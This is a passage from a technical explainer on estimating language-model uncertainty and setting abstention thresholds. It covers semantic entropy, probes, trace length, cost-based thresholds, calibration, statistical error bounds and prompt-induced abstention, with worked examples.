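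3. Estimate the probability P(c) of each meaning c. If the service returns token probabilities, add up those of the answers in the group and rescale so that the groups sum to 1. Otherwise use the group's share of the samples.
4. Compute the entropy over meanings:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Suppose the ten samples fall into three meanings, with 7, 2 and 1 samples. Then

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

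in nats, the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten samples mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0, even if no two use the same words. If all ten mean different things, it is ln 10, or 2.30.

Semantic entropy and agreement don't always rank questions the same way. Ten samples that split 5 and 5 have an entropy of 0.69, lower than the 0.80 above, although each answer has only half the samples and the most common answer above had 70%. An operator who shows users the most common answer may therefore prefer agreement. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of uncertainty. If a model gives a different answer from its usual one 10% of the time, all ten samples will still agree 35% of the time.

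Grouping the answers also takes computation. Each new answer must be compared with one member of every existing group, so ten answers need between 9 comparisons, if they all agree, and 45, if they all differ. Each comparison takes two checks. The judge can also separate answers over differences that don't matter. One model, asked when a television service was launched, sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The method put these in different groups and flagged a sound answer.

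Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six older models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school mathematics. They left out the source passages that some datasets include, because the models got too few questions wrong with them. For grading, they used a separate answer sampled with little randomness. Over the 30 pairs of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without the grouping, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. Semantic entropy did about equally well with and without token probabilities.

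They also tested longer text, using 150 factual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. The method turned each claim into questions, had the model answer each question three more times, and averaged the entropy. It gave the best accuracy when the system kept at least 80% of the claims. When the system kept fewer, P(True) was slightly more accurate.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation this method needs. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a linear probe to estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations, which removes the need for repeated samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) instead uses a Bayesian estimate.

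### Reasoning models, trace length and probes

Semantic entropy has lost most of the lead it had in 2024 on newer reasoning models. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 uncertainty scores on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, open models with 24 to 31 billion parameters. The comparison used 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering mixed subjects, olympiad mathematics, graduate-level knowledge and trivia.

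One of the scores was the number of tokens the model wrote. Models tend to write more when they are going to be wrong, and counting tokens takes almost no computation. Devic, Peale and colleagues had already proposed this as a confidence score in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025). To find out how much the other scores' performance depended on length, Braun and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups of similar length, measured the AUROC within each group and averaged the results.

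| Score | Extra generation | AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | None | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average token entropy | None | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| P(True) | One short call | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Direction fitted to labelled data | None | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| U-Lens | None | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Sampling ten extra answers gave almost no improvement over the average token entropy of the first one. P(True) was barely better than guessing. The comparison didn't include stated confidence, so we don't know whether the combination that worked well for Del and colleagues would have beaten these scores.

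The best score, U-Lens, uses the model's activations but needs no graded answers. It starts from lists of words that express doubt or certainty and finds the directions in the activations that push the model towards the doubtful words. It then measures the activations along these directions at the end of the reasoning and multiplies the result by the average token entropy. An ordinary probe learns from graded answers, as in the last section, but here it reads the activations at the end of the answer rather than the end of the question.

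Length can be a useful signal despite the fall from 0.69 to 0.52, but it works much better on some questions than on others. Althoubi measured AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.97 for length on open-ended mathematics, but 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, where the length of answers varies less. For all eight models tested, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 on benchmarks other than the one used for development. A length threshold set on mathematics could easily fail on medical questions. A later section covers using length to decide when to involve a person.

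Some signals predict correctness only because they track the length of the reasoning trace. The number of words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's traces predicted whether its answers to mathematics problems were correct, with an AUROC of 0.81. After Althoubi removed the part that length could explain, the AUROC fell to 0.47. *SELFDOUBT* uses a more careful version that compares the doubt a model expresses with how often it checks its work. Such methods appeal to operators because many commercial reasoning models don't provide token probabilities, but operators who try one should compare it with a plain token count.

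### The same wrong answer every time

Agreement and semantic entropy detect answers that vary. If a model has learned something false and repeats it in every sample, both scores indicate complete confidence. Farquhar and colleagues aimed their method at arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, and explicitly excluded errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong.

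In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied consistent errors, which they defined as cases where the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning as that answer. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

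The researchers then measured how well several scores separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia.

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
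| Probe, same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe with a second model, same set | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition, since the test selected errors on which the samples agreed. Token probabilities and P(True) also lost much of their value, which the selection doesn't explain as directly because they use different evidence. Probes held up best, which suggests that the activations contain some trace of the error even when the samples agree.

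Consistent errors limit how far an agreement threshold can reduce selective risk. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and its samples agree completely on 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The strictest threshold would still accept 70 answers, 10 of them wrong, for a selective risk of 14%. More samples would hardly help, because the model would repeat the same 10 errors.

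Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi took each question that a model got wrong at least twice in eight samples and calculated the chance that two of its wrong answers matched:

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and n_a is the number that gave wrong answer a. If five samples are wrong and three of them give the same answer, while the other two differ, C is 6/20, or 0.3. On one set of competition problems, C was 0.38 for Qwen3-8B without reasoning and 0.51 with it. C was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and two model sizes. Reasoning also made the models more accurate overall, but agreement predicted correctness slightly less well. On the four benchmarks not used for development, the AUROC of agreement for Qwen3-8B was 0.87 without reasoning and 0.81 with it.

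A second model can catch some of these errors, because different models tend to make different errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues ran a second model on the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two probes' scores. The second model only has to process the question and answer once, without generating any text. A larger model from a different family worked best, but even a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC on one set of consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.85.

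### Correct answers and answerable questions

All these scores are meant to predict whether an answer is right, and the earlier figures from Wagner showed that output confidence is a poor guide to whether a question has an answer. The average scores for one model, Gemma 2 2B, show why. Wagner rescaled each score so that 0 was about average. Output confidence was 0.77 for questions the model answered correctly, −0.23 for those it got wrong and −0.05 for those with no answer. It was therefore similar for unanswerable questions and questions the model got wrong, and slightly higher for the unanswerable ones. A score trained on the activations to detect unanswerable questions averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same three groups. It clearly separated unanswerable questions from the rest, but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

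Asking the model doesn't solve the problem. On the Reddit questions with false premises, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.58 across the five models. Asking directly whether the question rested on a false assumption raised the AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.67 for four models but lowered it to 0.43 for the fifth, which classified nearly every question as sound.

A system can use both scores by answering only if each one meets its own threshold. Wagner tried this with Llama 3.1-8B, aiming to answer no more than 15% of the unanswerable questions and to let through no more than half of the wrong answers. One threshold on output confidence kept 31% of the correct answers, and two thresholds kept 75%. The test contained only 16 correct answers, so these percentages represent 5 and 12 answers. A single score trained to combine both signals kept 13. The evidence is therefore stronger for using both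 signals than for any particular way of combining them.

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, studied a related problem for systems that search documents, which is how to tell whether the passage given to the model contains the answer. They used the same kind of direction as the probe for factual questions in the last section, but took it from the difference between passages that contained the answer and passages that didn't. They left the language model's weights unchanged. The system reads the score from this direction before the model writes an answer, so it requires no extra generation.

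When asked whether the passage was sufficient, Qwen2.5-7B judged correctly 71.3% of the time across four datasets. Using the direction gave the correct judgement 82.5% of the time on the dataset it was derived from and 80.2% on the others. Two methods that trained the model to make the judgement reached 84.2% and 91.2% on the dataset they were trained on, but fell to 67.8% and 68.9% on the others, which is lower than the accuracy from asking the model. Training had apparently taught the model features of one dataset along with the judgement.

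Most of the direction's advantage over asking the model came from two datasets of questions that require several facts, where asking was right only 59% and 54% of the time. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of simpler reading questions, asking was as good as the direction. The transfer to new datasets also relied on exactly half of the test questions having an answer in the passage, which let Luo and colleagues set the threshold at the median score without any labels. Real users won't ask answerable and unanswerable questions in equal numbers, so an operator would need labelled examples to set the threshold.

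Operators without access to activations have fewer options. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) monitor the visible trace for 102 phrases such as "impossible to determine", and stop the model when they appear too often. They set the threshold using only answerable questions, so that the system rarely stops on one of those by mistake. They therefore don't have to anticipate every way a question can be faulty, but the method works only if the service shows the trace and the model expresses uncertainty in words.

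### Access, cost and failures

The table sets out what each signal needs and where it most often goes wrong.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per question | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | None | Mix doubt about wording with doubt about facts; can mislead after long reasoning |
| P(True) | Probability of one reply | One short call, or about ten answers in the longer version | Close to guessing on some recent reasoning models |
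| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens | Quality varies by model and subject |
| Agreement | Text | One or more full answers | Misses errors the model repeats every time |
| Semantic entropy | Text; token probabilities optional | About ten answers, plus comparisons of meaning | Misses repeated errors; may split answers that mean the same |
| Probe on the answer | Activations and graded answers | Almost none after training | Weaker on new kinds of question |
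| Trace length | Token count | None | Depends on subject and answer format |
| Answerability score | Activations and labelled questions | Almost none after training | Doesn't show whether the answer is right |

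## Setting the answer threshold from costs and test data

The scores in the last two sections rank answers, but a trigger also needs a threshold. To set it, the operator has to decide how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, and measure how often the model is right at each score.

### The cost rule

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, so that it takes c right answers to make up for one wrong one. If the success probability is p, the expected score from answering is

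p − c(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0, so the system should answer only when

p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 0.5 with c = 1, 0.8 with c = 4 and 0.9 with c = 9. With c = 0, which is how most benchmarks score models, the system should always answer.

Chow's rule from 1970 is the same rule in different units. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes. An error costs 1, a rejection costs d and a right answer costs nothing, so the system should answer when its confidence exceeds 1 − d. A rejection cost of 0.2 again gives a threshold of 0.8. The confidence estimate doesn't have to be exact as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold, so the system would answer at either 0.88 or 0.96.

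Abstaining can also earn a reward. If a right answer earns a, a wrong one loses b and an abstention earns g, the threshold becomes (b + g) / (a + b). *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) announced payoffs of 1, −1 and 0.4 to its models, which implies a threshold of 0.7, compared with 0.5 if abstaining earned nothing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that a penalty of c for errors leads to the same decisions as no penalty and a reward of c/(1 + c) for each abstention. This reward equals the confidence threshold for answering. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states the same rule but pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, where the formula gives 3.) Kalai, Nachum and colleagues told four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what an abstention would earn on 4,326 short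 factual questions. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have earned more points by abstaining on every question. Stating the rule in the prompt therefore isn't enough, and the operator needs a score whose accuracy they have checked.

Choosing c is often the hardest part. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, suggest pricing everything in dollars. The price of an error is the sum at which the operator would be indifferent between suffering the error and paying to avoid it, and abstentions and delays have prices too. If running costs are the same either way, the system should answer when

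p > 1 − (price of an abstention) / (price of an error)

They estimate the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice suits. They assume that the average payout is $500,000, that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a suit, that two-thirds of suits involve a real error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. About one error in 1,500 then leads to a suit, which puts the cost of an error at $333, although they also describe the estimate as about $1,000. If passing a case to a doctor costs $50, the answer threshold is 0.85 with the $333 estimate and 0.95 with the $1,000 estimate. Both estimates leave out the harm to patients who never sue, so the right threshold is probably higher still.

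### Choosing between four actions

A system that can also hand questions over should compare the expected score of every action. If an action costs k, its value is

p − c(1 − p) − k

Here p is the probability that whoever answers is right, and k is in the same units as the other scores, so a cost of 0.30 means 30% of the value of a right answer. The table shows one question with c = 4.

| Action | Success probability | Expected score of the answer | Hand-over cost | Value |
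|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Small model answers | 0.60 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Large model answers | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Person answers | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

This question should go to the person. If the review cost were 0.60 instead of 0.30, the person's value would fall to 0.15 and the large model should answer. Their values are equal at a review cost of 0.55. With the review cost at 0.30, the person is the better choice only when c is above 1.5.

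Like the router described earlier, these comparisons need true probabilities. With c = 4, overestimating a success probability by 0.10 raises the calculated value by 0.50. If the large model's true chance of success were 0.75, its value would be −0.30 and abstaining would be better than using it. An operator could easily overestimate this chance by using the large model's average accuracy. Zellinger and Thomson (2024), in *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, found that the same questions tended to be hard for Llama 3 models of three sizes, so the questions a small model hands over are harder than average for the large one too.

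The table also assumes that users see whatever the large model writes. The system could instead score the large model's answer and abstain if it looks doubtful. Suppose the score splits such questions into two equal groups, with success probabilities of 0.97 and 0.73. Answering only the first group gives 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.375, nearly twice the original 0.20. With several models and several chances to abstain, an operator has to choose the thresholds together. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) does this by minimising the sum of the share of questions answered wrongly, the weighted cost and the weighted abstention rate.

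### An example with 1,000 questions

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule isn't appropriate when confidence scores are estimates. The operator can instead run the system on labelled questions and see how it would have performed at each threshold.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 labelled questions and sorts the model's answers by confidence score into five bands of 200. The model gets 196 right in the top band, and 190, 170, 130 and 74 in the next four. Setting the answer threshold at each boundary between bands gives the following results.

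| Bands answered | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Selective risk | Total score, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top band | 20% | 196 | 4 | 2.0% | 180 |
| Top two | 40% | 386 | 14 | 3.5% | 330 |
| Top three | 60% | 556 | 44 | 7.3% | 380 |
| Top four | 80% | 686 | 114 | 14.3% | 230 |
| All five | 100% | 760 | 240 | 24.0% | −200 |

With c = 4, the best choice is to answer 60% of the questions. This agrees with the cost rule, since its threshold of 0.8 lies between the model's accuracy in the third band (85%) and the fourth (65%). Compared with answering every question, the system shows users 196 fewer wrong answers and withholds 204 right ones.

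The threshold applies to the least certain answers that the system accepts, while selective risk is an average over all accepted answers. An operator who took a threshold of 0.8 to mean that at most 20% of accepted answers could be wrong would choose 80% coverage, where selective risk is 14.3%. But 70 of the 200 answers in the fourth band are wrong, so adding that band lowers the total score from 380 to 230.

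The operator doesn't need to know c precisely, because in this example answering three bands is best for any c between about 1.9 and 5.7. Coverage would move to 80% at c = 1 and to 40% at c = 9. Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation over a range of prices, because the best choice is often the same across much of it.

### The area under the risk-coverage curve

The coverage and selective risk columns trace the system's risk-coverage curve. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the area under this curve. If r(v) is the selective risk at coverage v, Zhang and colleagues define it as

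AURC = ∫ r(v) dv, for v from 0 to 1

A lower area is better. Averaging the five selective risks in the table gives an area of roughly 10.2%. A score that ranked answers at random would have a selective risk of about 24% at every coverage, so its area would be the same. A perfect score would rank all 240 wrong answers last. Its selective risk would be zero up to 60% coverage, 5% at 80% and 24% at 100%, for an average of 5.8%.

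The area depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the score. A model that gets 5% of questions wrong has an area of about 5% even if its score is random, which is lower than the 5.8% of the perfect score above. The area also includes coverages that the operator will never use. Suppose a second score has 0, 8, 46, 58 and 128 wrong answers in its five bands. Its area is 9.8%, slightly better than the first score's 10.2%. But with c = 4, its best total is 360, at a coverage of 40%, and the first score reaches 380. An operator who knows roughly what errors cost should compare scores near the coverage they expect to use.

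### Recalibration

A threshold of 0.8 on an unadjusted score can have a very different effect from the same threshold on a true probability. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) asked eleven models to list the information each question required and to state their confidence in each item. The system answered if the average confidence reached a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 lowered coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7% and selective risk from 11.5% to 11.2%. A threshold of 0.90 lowered coverage to 87.6% and selective risk to 10.3%. Şenol classes 69% of the abstentions at that threshold as lost value, meaning that the system would have answered correctly. Under the cost rule, those abstentions are worthwhile on average only if c is above about 2.2.

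Recalibration maps scores onto the frequencies observed in labelled data. Temperature scaling, a popular method, uses one number, T. For a single probability p, it divides the log-odds by T:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = ln(p / (1 − p))

The operator picks the T that makes the new probabilities best fit the labelled outcomes. A T above 1 corrects overconfidence by pulling probabilities towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875 and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.67, and a threshold of 0.8 on the corrected probability corresponds to 0.94 on the original score. Because T is the only adjustable number, the method can't correct a score that is too high in one range and too low in another.

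Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits the rising step function closest to the observed outcomes. In the 1,000-question example, it would assign the bands probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.37. If the third band had been right 64% of the time and the fourth 66%, the method would merge them and give both 0.65, because a higher score cannot map to a lower probability. This flexibility requires more labelled data, and merging two bands means their questions are no longer ranked against each other.

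Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the score, so it can shift scores as well as stretch them. Zellinger and Thomson (2024) found that the standard version works poorly for language models because so many of the models' probabilities lie close to 1. Before fitting the regression, they replace each probability p with ln(1/(1 − p)), which turns 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 into 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2. With this change, 50 to 100 labelled examples were enough for good calibration, and the calibration error was half that of the standard version.

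### Promising an error limit

Fifty labelled examples may be enough to recalibrate a score, but they are too few to guarantee a strict limit on errors. Even if a system makes no errors in 50 answers, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 5.8%. Any limit an operator promises has to allow for chance variation in the sample.

At 40% coverage, the system in the example made 14 errors in 400 answers. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the error rate b at which 14 or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

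Σ C(400, j) b^j (1 − b)^(400 − j) = 0.05, summed over j from 0 to 14

Here C(400, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of 400. The solution is about 5.4%, so the operator can say with 95% confidence that the true selective risk is no higher than that. With the same error rate over 4,000 answers, the bound would be about 4.0%.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound by adding √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the measured rate, where n is the number of answers and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For the same 400 answers, this bound is 9.6%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) offers both bounds, but the exact one loses much less coverage when answers are graded right or wrong.

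*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calculates the exact bound for a series of thresholds and chooses the loosest one whose bound stays within the limit. When several thresholds are tried, each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can exceed 5%, and the operator may pick that one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of thresholds, so with five thresholds each bound has to hold with 99% confidence.

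| Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Bound, threshold fixed in advance | Bound, corrected for five thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 of 200 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| 40% | 14 of 400 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| 60% | 44 of 600 | 7.3% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 80% | 114 of 800 | 14.3% | 16.4% | 17.4% |
| 100% | 240 of 1,000 | 24.0% | 26.3% | 27.3% |

If the operator wants to promise a selective risk of at most 10%, the system can answer 60% of questions with a threshold fixed in advance, but only 40% with the correction. For a limit of 5%, the correction rules out all five thresholds.

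*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves that an operator can choose the threshold on one set of questions and calculate the bound on another without any correction. This works only if the operator keeps the two sets strictly separate, and it requires more labelled questions.

The operator can also test thresholds in order, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first one that fails. This needs no correction either, because the operator can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In the example, the first three thresholds pass a 10% limit and the fourth fails, so the system can answer 60% of questions.

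Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search, which tries about log₂ m thresholds for m labelled examples, so with 1,000 questions they would divide δ by 10. They tested six error limits from 1% to 6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, using about 5,000 images to choose thresholds and about 5,000 others for testing. The measured error stayed within its bound every time, and at the 1% limit the classifier classified 79% of the images. But a stricter threshold can raise selective risk if it mostly removes right answers, so a binary search can miss a threshold that would have met the limit.

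All these bounds assume that the labelled answers are independent, which they aren't if several respond to the same question. In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026), one trigger kept 1,724 answers, of which 62 were wrong. Treating the answers as independent gave a bound of 4.4%, but they came from only 373 problems, and counting each problem once raised the bound to 5.6%. Across eleven triggers, this correction made the bounds 1.26 to 2.58 times as large.

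### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a threshold, and the score need not be a probability. They require the labelled questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Questions drawn independently from the same source meet this condition.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, score an answer by how many of ten further samples match it. Let W(t) be the share of all labelled questions that the system answers wrongly at threshold t, with abstentions counted as not wrong. For n labelled questions and a limit α, they choose the lowest t for which

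(n / (n + 1)) · W(t) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected share of new questions answered wrongly is then at most α. The safety margin for sampling error is about 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 questions, compared with 3.9 points for a 95% Hoeffding bound. The guarantee is weaker, though, because it holds on average over possible labelled sets, and the threshold from one particular set can lead to a share of wrong answers above α. The paper also gives versions of the guarantee that hold with high probability.

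The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of the questions answered, which is selective risk. In the 1,000-question example with α = 5%, the method would answer 60% of questions because the 44 wrong answers are 4.4% of the total, but 7.3% of the answers users saw would be wrong. A system that answered only 4% of questions, all incorrectly, would also meet the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues chose this measure because it cannot increase as the threshold rises, which their proof requires.

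The experiments used a Gemini Pro model on 4,000 questions about the order of events, many with long answers. With a 10% limit on wrong answers and 3,200 labelled questions, the system answered about 8% of questions wrongly, whether it scored answers by matching samples or by log-probability. It abstained on 12% of questions when using matching samples and 22% when using log-probability. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well.

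Automatic grading weakened the guarantee. A measure based on shared words misjudged 45 of 100 answers to the questions about events, so the researchers used the language model as a judge instead. They could show only that the error rate measured this way was at most 5 percentage points below the true rate, so a measured rate of 5% could mean a true rate of 10%.

Later work has aimed at selective risk itself. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that users can already see whether the system has answered, so they need to know how likely a given answer is to be right. Their lower bound on this probability follows from Bayes' rule:

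P(right, given an answer) ≥ (share of right answers kept × overall accuracy) / (coverage + 1/(n + 1))

At 60% coverage in the example, the formula gives an accuracy of about 92.4%, or a selective risk of 7.6%. The exact binomial bound on that risk was 9.3%. The two differ partly because the formula treats the accuracy observed in the labelled sample as the true accuracy, which is correct only on average over many samples. Across six datasets, their method got an average of 75% of its answers right.

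*LEC* (2025) also replaces the worst-case bound with a condition on averages. For a limit α, each accepted wrong answer adds 1 − α to a total, each accepted right answer subtracts α, and the expected total must be zero or less. At 40% coverage, the example has 14 wrong answers and 386 right ones, so with α = 5% the total is 14 × 0.95 − 386 × 0.05 = −6. Before any allowance for sample size, the system could therefore answer 40% of questions. The exact bound would have ruled this out, because at 5.4% it is above the limit. *LEC* can set the thresholds of two models together, so that the limit applies to the system as a whole.

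This total can rise or fall as the threshold changes, because right and wrong answers move it in opposite directions. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that the standard finite-sample conformal guarantee therefore doesn't apply. The paper's own guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the number of labelled questions grows. With a few hundred labelled questions, an exact binomial bound for a threshold chosen in advance is safer.

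### Limits on average

These limits hold on average over questions like those in the labelled set, not for each individual question, and only for the exact system the operator tested. A new prompt, model or grading method requires a new calculation. A later section covers what happens when users start to ask different questions.

A system can also meet its limit while failing badly on one kind of question. Suppose 60 of the 600 questions answered in the example are about drug doses, and they account for 18 of the 44 wrong answers. The selective risk is then 30% on drug doses and 4.8% on everything else, but the overall risk is still 7.3% and its bound is still 9.3%. An operator who labels questions by topic can calculate a separate bound for each topic. With only 60 answers, the bound for drug doses is about 41%, so a useful bound for a rare but dangerous topic requires many more labelled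 examples.

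## Abstaining by threshold, by prompt or by training

The thresholds in the last section are applied outside the model, to answers it has already written. An operator can also tell the model in its prompt when to say "I don't know", or train it to do so.

A threshold applied outside the model lets the operator adjust coverage. In the 1,000-question example, the operator could move from 60% coverage to 40% by changing one number, and two services where errors do different amounts of harm could share one model. A model trained to abstain has a single answer rate built in, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it gives one point on a plot of risk against coverage, while varying a threshold gives a curve. Adding a threshold to the trained model can only remove more answers, because the model produced no answers to the questions it declined. An operator can reword a prompt at any time, but it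 is hard to predict how far coverage will move.

### Abstaining by prompt

The simplest prompt is an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Zong and colleagues tried this on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts. Coverage, the share of questions answered, ranged from 70.4% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B.

Their own prompt, I-CALM, asks the model to state its confidence, announces the payoffs described in the last section (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining) and lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The model then decides for itself whether to answer. If it abstains, the researchers ask for its best guess, which shows whether it withheld a right answer or a wrong one. They summarise the result as

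J = share of wrong answers withheld − share of right answers withheld

J is 1 for perfect abstention and about 0 for random abstention. The table compares the simple prompt, I-CALM, and an external threshold on stated confidence, set to match I-CALM's coverage.

| Model | Method | Coverage | Selective risk | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" prompt | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.345 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.444 |
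| GPT-5 mini | Threshold | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.482 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | "I don't know" prompt | 70.4% | 32.5% | 0.306 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 0.380 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Threshold | 70.6% | 33.0% | 0.328 |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" prompt | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.006 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 0.490 |
| Llama 3 8B | Threshold | 44.7% | 57.1% | 0.275 |

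Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved J by 28.7% on average over the threshold. Most of that gain came from Llama, where J rose by 78%. For GPT-5 mini, the threshold was better. Even with I-CALM, more than half of Llama's accepted answers were wrong.

Each part of the prompt affects coverage. GPT-5 mini's coverage was 56% with the full prompt. It fell to 25% without the request for confidence, but rose to 76% without the payoffs and to 68% without the principles. Selective risk was 42% to 43% in the last two cases.

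An operator can use payoffs to make a model more cautious, but not to set a precise threshold. In tests without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have moved GPT-5 mini's threshold from 0.7 to 0.99, but its selective risk barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 should have stopped the model answering altogether, since a right answer earned only 1. Selective risk fell to 28.5%, but the model still answered 68% of the questions it could get right.

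Şenol's Chain-of-Self-Questioning combines a prompt with an outside threshold. The method, described in the last section, averages a model's confidence in the information a question requires, and it takes three model calls per question. Şenol compared it with ordinary step-by-step prompting, using a threshold of 0.90.

| Questions | Models | Coverage | Wrong, before → after | Right, before → after |
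|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, 817 multiple-choice | 11 | 87.6% | 13.1% → 8.9% | 86.9% → 78.6% |
| Natural Questions, 300 short-answer | 5 | 83.0% | 41.2% → 27.4% | 58.8% → 55.6% |

The percentages are shares of all questions. Wrong answers fell for every model on both sets. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the system lost about two right answers for each wrong one it avoided. On Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches, it avoided about four wrong answers for each right one it lost. Withholding 12.4% of answers at random would have cut wrong answers on TruthfulQA from 13.1% to 11.5%, which is a little over a third of the fall the system achieved there.

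### Confidence and the model's own decision

Prompting can work only if a model's decision to abstain depends on something related to its chance of being wrong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether this decision depends on the model's confidence or the difficulty of the question. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and got 63.7% right. When given a fifth option, to abstain, it chose this for 56.6% of the questions.

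They then fitted the formula

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C · confidence + β_D · difficulty)

where σ is the logistic function. Confidence is the recalibrated probability that GPT-4o gave to its answer before it had the option to abstain. The difficulty score is the share of 20 runs, with the options shuffled, in which GPT-4o answered correctly, so it is close to what earlier sections call success probability.

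Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as difficulty, and difficulty added little once the formula included confidence. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. But confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² of only 0.11, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, so much of the variation in abstention remains unexplained.

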